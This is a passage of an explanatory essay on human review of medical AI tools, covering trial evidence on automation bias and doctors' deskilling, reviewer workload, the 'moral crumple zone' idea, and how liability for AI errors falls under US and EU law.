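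*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with similar results. In the first, by Goh and colleagues (2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion, but doctors with AI again did not clearly outperform AI alone. All three trials used test cases, which give the AI a tidy description that somebody in a clinic would have to obtain from the patient.

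*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the German study, reports that the gain in cancers found with AI would have fallen only from about 18 per cent to 16.7 per cent if nobody had read the examinations that the AI labelled normal, which were more than half of the total. Reading them therefore found very few extra cancers. But radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these examinations, against 30 seconds on those the AI left unclassified. The AI may have missed little, or the radiologists may have looked too briefly to notice what it missed.

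### Skill without the machine

A reviewer also has to keep the skill to do the job unaided. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Afterwards, doctors did some examinations with AI and some without. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that in examinations without AI, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of cases before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

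Zhou points out that the study was observational, did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and did not make clear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to an examination without AI. The two groups of patients also differed, but one difference makes the result more convincing, because the later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. However, detection of advanced adenomas barely changed.

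Other doctors debated the study in letters to the journal. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argued that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when AI takes over one part, and that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails. The Polish team replied that its work was "hypothesis-generating" and suggested that if AI weakens doctors' unaided work, trials that use the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit.

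A prospective trial in Norway did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
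|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group became significantly worse. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the earlier odds (uncertainty range 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate, 0.69, lies outside that range, although the two studies counted different things. The result for inexperienced doctors is weaker because several of them did very few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, but doctors' skills could have changed for other reasons over the study's three years.

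The Polish and Norwegian studies also addressed different questions. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. A hospital that uses AI daily and relies on its doctors when the system breaks down is closer to the Polish case, because the doctors have no time to regain lost skills before they must work without it.

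### Minutes per case

Suppose one doctor at the general practice has an hour a day to check 20 drafts, or three minutes each. A proper check, in which she opens the patient's record and reads the latest blood tests, takes 90 seconds. The practice then begins handling requests for neighbouring practices, and her share rises to 200 drafts. Checking them all properly would take five hours, but she still has only one, which leaves 18 seconds per draft.

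If the doctor checks drafts properly for the full hour, she gets through 40 and approves the other 160 unread. About two of the 200 drafts are wrong. Even if she catches nine in ten errors in the drafts she checks, roughly eight wrong approvals per 1,000 requests will reach patients, four times the limit. If she instead spends 18 seconds on every draft, nobody knows how many errors she will catch, because the trial behind the nine-in-ten figure tested doctors who had time to read. In both cases the documented process is unchanged, because a doctor still approves every draft.

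Time pressure may also make mistakes worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. They replaced a correct judgement with wrong AI advice in about 7 per cent of assessments, with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth under pressure.

AI can add to the reviewer's work as well as reduce it. A New York health system studied in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) generated drafts for all patient messages, including the 80 per cent that received no reply. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replacing one of two human readers with AI halved the number of human readings but increased disputed cases by 53 per cent. Total reading time still fell by an estimated 40 per cent, assuming a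 disputed case takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, but difficult cases made up more of the remaining work.

### Keeping review effective

A practice can measure its doctors' vigilance by mixing drafts with known errors into the queue and blocking any that a doctor approves. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. As with the flawed welds, the doctors would have to catch 29 planted errors in a row to show that they miss no more than one in ten. At one a day, that would take about six working weeks. The planted errors must resemble real ones, and reviewing them takes time that the doctors may not have.

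In a blind second reading, the doctor decides before seeing the AI's output, as with Paige's software in the United States. This removes most of the time saving, so a practice might use it only for a random share of requests. The practice could then measure how often the doctor and the tool disagree when they answer independently, which it cannot learn from the record of approved drafts.

To preserve unaided skills, van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and auditing performance separately with and without it. If the AI helps patients, those examined while it is off lose that benefit. Simulation avoids this problem but is less like real work.

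Warnings about doubtful advice can help reviewers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked with ChatGPT advice that was wrong in half the cases. Those who also saw the system's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher. But the rating came from three other language models, so if they all shared an error, the doctor would see it rated green.

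Review is hardest when the reviewer steps in only occasionally. Sujan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, describe a nurse who now checks about 70 pieces of information before starting an insulin infusion. An automated pump would do the checks and call the nurse only when it detected a complication. The nurse would then have to take over a case they had not been following. The University of York's *Handling change during operation* recommends deciding in advance how far the AI's authority extends and what it does during a handover, and rehearsing handovers with staff.

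### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

Accountability drift is a growing gap between who controls a safety-critical function and who answers for its failures. As a medical practice gives an AI more autonomy in stages, its doctors lose control faster than they lose responsibility. For example, a doctor who at first reviews and decides on every prescription before it is issued sees only one in ten once the practice moves to sampling, but the doctor's name may still appear on all of them.

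The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and in Elish's account the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its maker. In 2024 the intensive-care doctor Tom Lawton and colleagues applied a similar idea to medicine. They argued that clinicians could become "liability sinks", legally responsible for AI-related harm they had little power to prevent, because patients find it easier to sue over a clinician's negligence than over faulty software.

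The case that best fits Elish's idea is from Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Uber had earlier cut the staff in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Investigators criticised Uber for doing too little about drivers' complacency, but they also found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, so she was partly responsible.

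Other cases fit less well. After Hatfield, the courts convicted companies of safety offences, but no individuals. In August 2025 a Florida jury considered a fatal crash in which a Tesla driver using Autopilot had reached for a dropped phone. The jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to the driver, who was responsible for supervising the system, and one-third to Tesla, which it ordered to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages.

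In medicine, the liability sink is still mainly a prediction. When Michelle Mello and Neel Guha reviewed American court decisions for the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, they found so few about AI that they drew largely on cases about older software. Employers and insurers also usually pay any damages. In England, state schemes cover NHS hospitals and general practices, so an individual doctor is more likely to lose their reputation or licence than their personal assets.

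### Who is liable at each rung

In an American malpractice claim, the patient must show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague and that this caused the injury. A product claim against the maker requires a defect, and American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The maker can often argue that it warned the doctor, who was responsible for protecting the patient. Premarket approval by the FDA blocks most state-law claims about a device's safety, but 510(k) clearance generally does not, so makers of most AI devices lack that protection.

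The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product however the maker supplies it. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the maker refuses. The maker is therefore potentially liable at every stage of deployment, and a doctor's failure to catch the error does not reduce what the maker owes the patient. National law still governs claims against the doctor or hospital. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026).

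The table applies these rules to the prescription tool. The answers are likely rather than settled, because courts have decided so few cases.

| Tool's role | Likeliest target of a US claim | Maker's likeliest defence in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical help | The doctor who decided | The doctor's decision caused the harm, not the sorting |
| Advice | The doctor, for following or ignoring it unreasonably | The advice was only one factor |
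| Action after prior review | The doctor who approved the draft, and the practice | The tool is safe enough for use with a reviewer |
| Action with retrospective review | The practice, for sending replies unread; the doctor, if the review was careless | The practice used the tool outside its intended role |
| Action with sampling | The practice, for leaving most replies unread | The same |
| Action alone | The practice, for its choice and monitoring of the tool; the maker, if the court accepts a product claim | The error rate is as low as people can reasonably expect |

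The maker could argue that the practice used the tool beyond its intended role, but that defence is weaker if the maker could foresee such use. The maker would not have this defence if it had advertised the tool for use without review.

### Updates under the EU directive

Under the old EU rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that a defect had probably not existed when the product went on sale. Under the new directive, the maker loses this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a product stays within the maker's control as long as the maker can still supply updates. A prescription tool that runs in the cloud could therefore stay within its maker's control for its whole life.

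Product Law Perspective (2026) says that makers also lose a separate defence, which is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This seems to overstate the directive's exception for updates, which refers only to the first defence. The article correctly notes that a maker cannot exclude its liability by contract, which would rule out a cap like the one in Doctronic's terms of service.

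The new rules cover products put on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved forward by one day. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a substantial modification or update may also bring an older product under the rules. Patients in some countries may have to wait, because each state must pass its own law. By June only Hungary had done so, and on 4 December Ireland had not published a draft. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed similar treatment of software in October 2026, but its final report is not due until late 2027.

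### Proposed remedies

One proposal is to license AI as a practitioner. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify to prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA approved or cleared it. A licensing board could limit what the system may treat, require a supervised period and suspend it after errors. But a doctor's licence works partly because the doctor fears losing a career, which is a deterrent that doesn't apply to software. An update could also replace the system that passed the test. Since software owns nothing, a patient would still need someone else to sue, and courts might treat a licensed system as a practitioner instead of a product, which could make it harder to sue the maker.

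A simpler remedy is for each organisation to name someone who answers for the AI's role. Matheson advises companies to establish who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance and who decides on remedial action. The practice could require one partner to sign every reduction in review. This would make the decision visible, but the partner could become another crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Boeing's chief engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor. The named person therefore needs access to the error records and the power to restore full review, even when colleagues object to the cost.

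Compulsory insurance would ensure that money was available if the maker went bankrupt. Insurers could also charge more for riskier arrangements, such as sampling. But they have few past claims to base their prices on, and one faulty update could injure every customer's patients on the same day. Ordinary liability insurance pays only when somebody is legally liable, so it does not settle who should be liable.

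The most direct remedy for accountability drift is to move liability to the maker as human review is withdrawn. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for some criminal offences. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person behind the wheel is not responsible for how it drives, and the company that obtained the authorisation is responsible for its safety. The person becomes responsible again once the car has signalled them to take over and they have had time to do so.

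Makers could object that a hospital, unlike a driver, chooses how much review to remove and how many cases to give each reviewer. If removing review also reduced the hospital's liability, the hospital would have a reason to remove too much. A fairer rule would make the maker liable for errors in the roles it sells the tool for, and the hospital liable for using the tool beyond those roles or setting workloads that make the agreed review impossible. To apply this rule, a court would need a record of the tool's role on the day of the error and of how long the doctor had the draft open.
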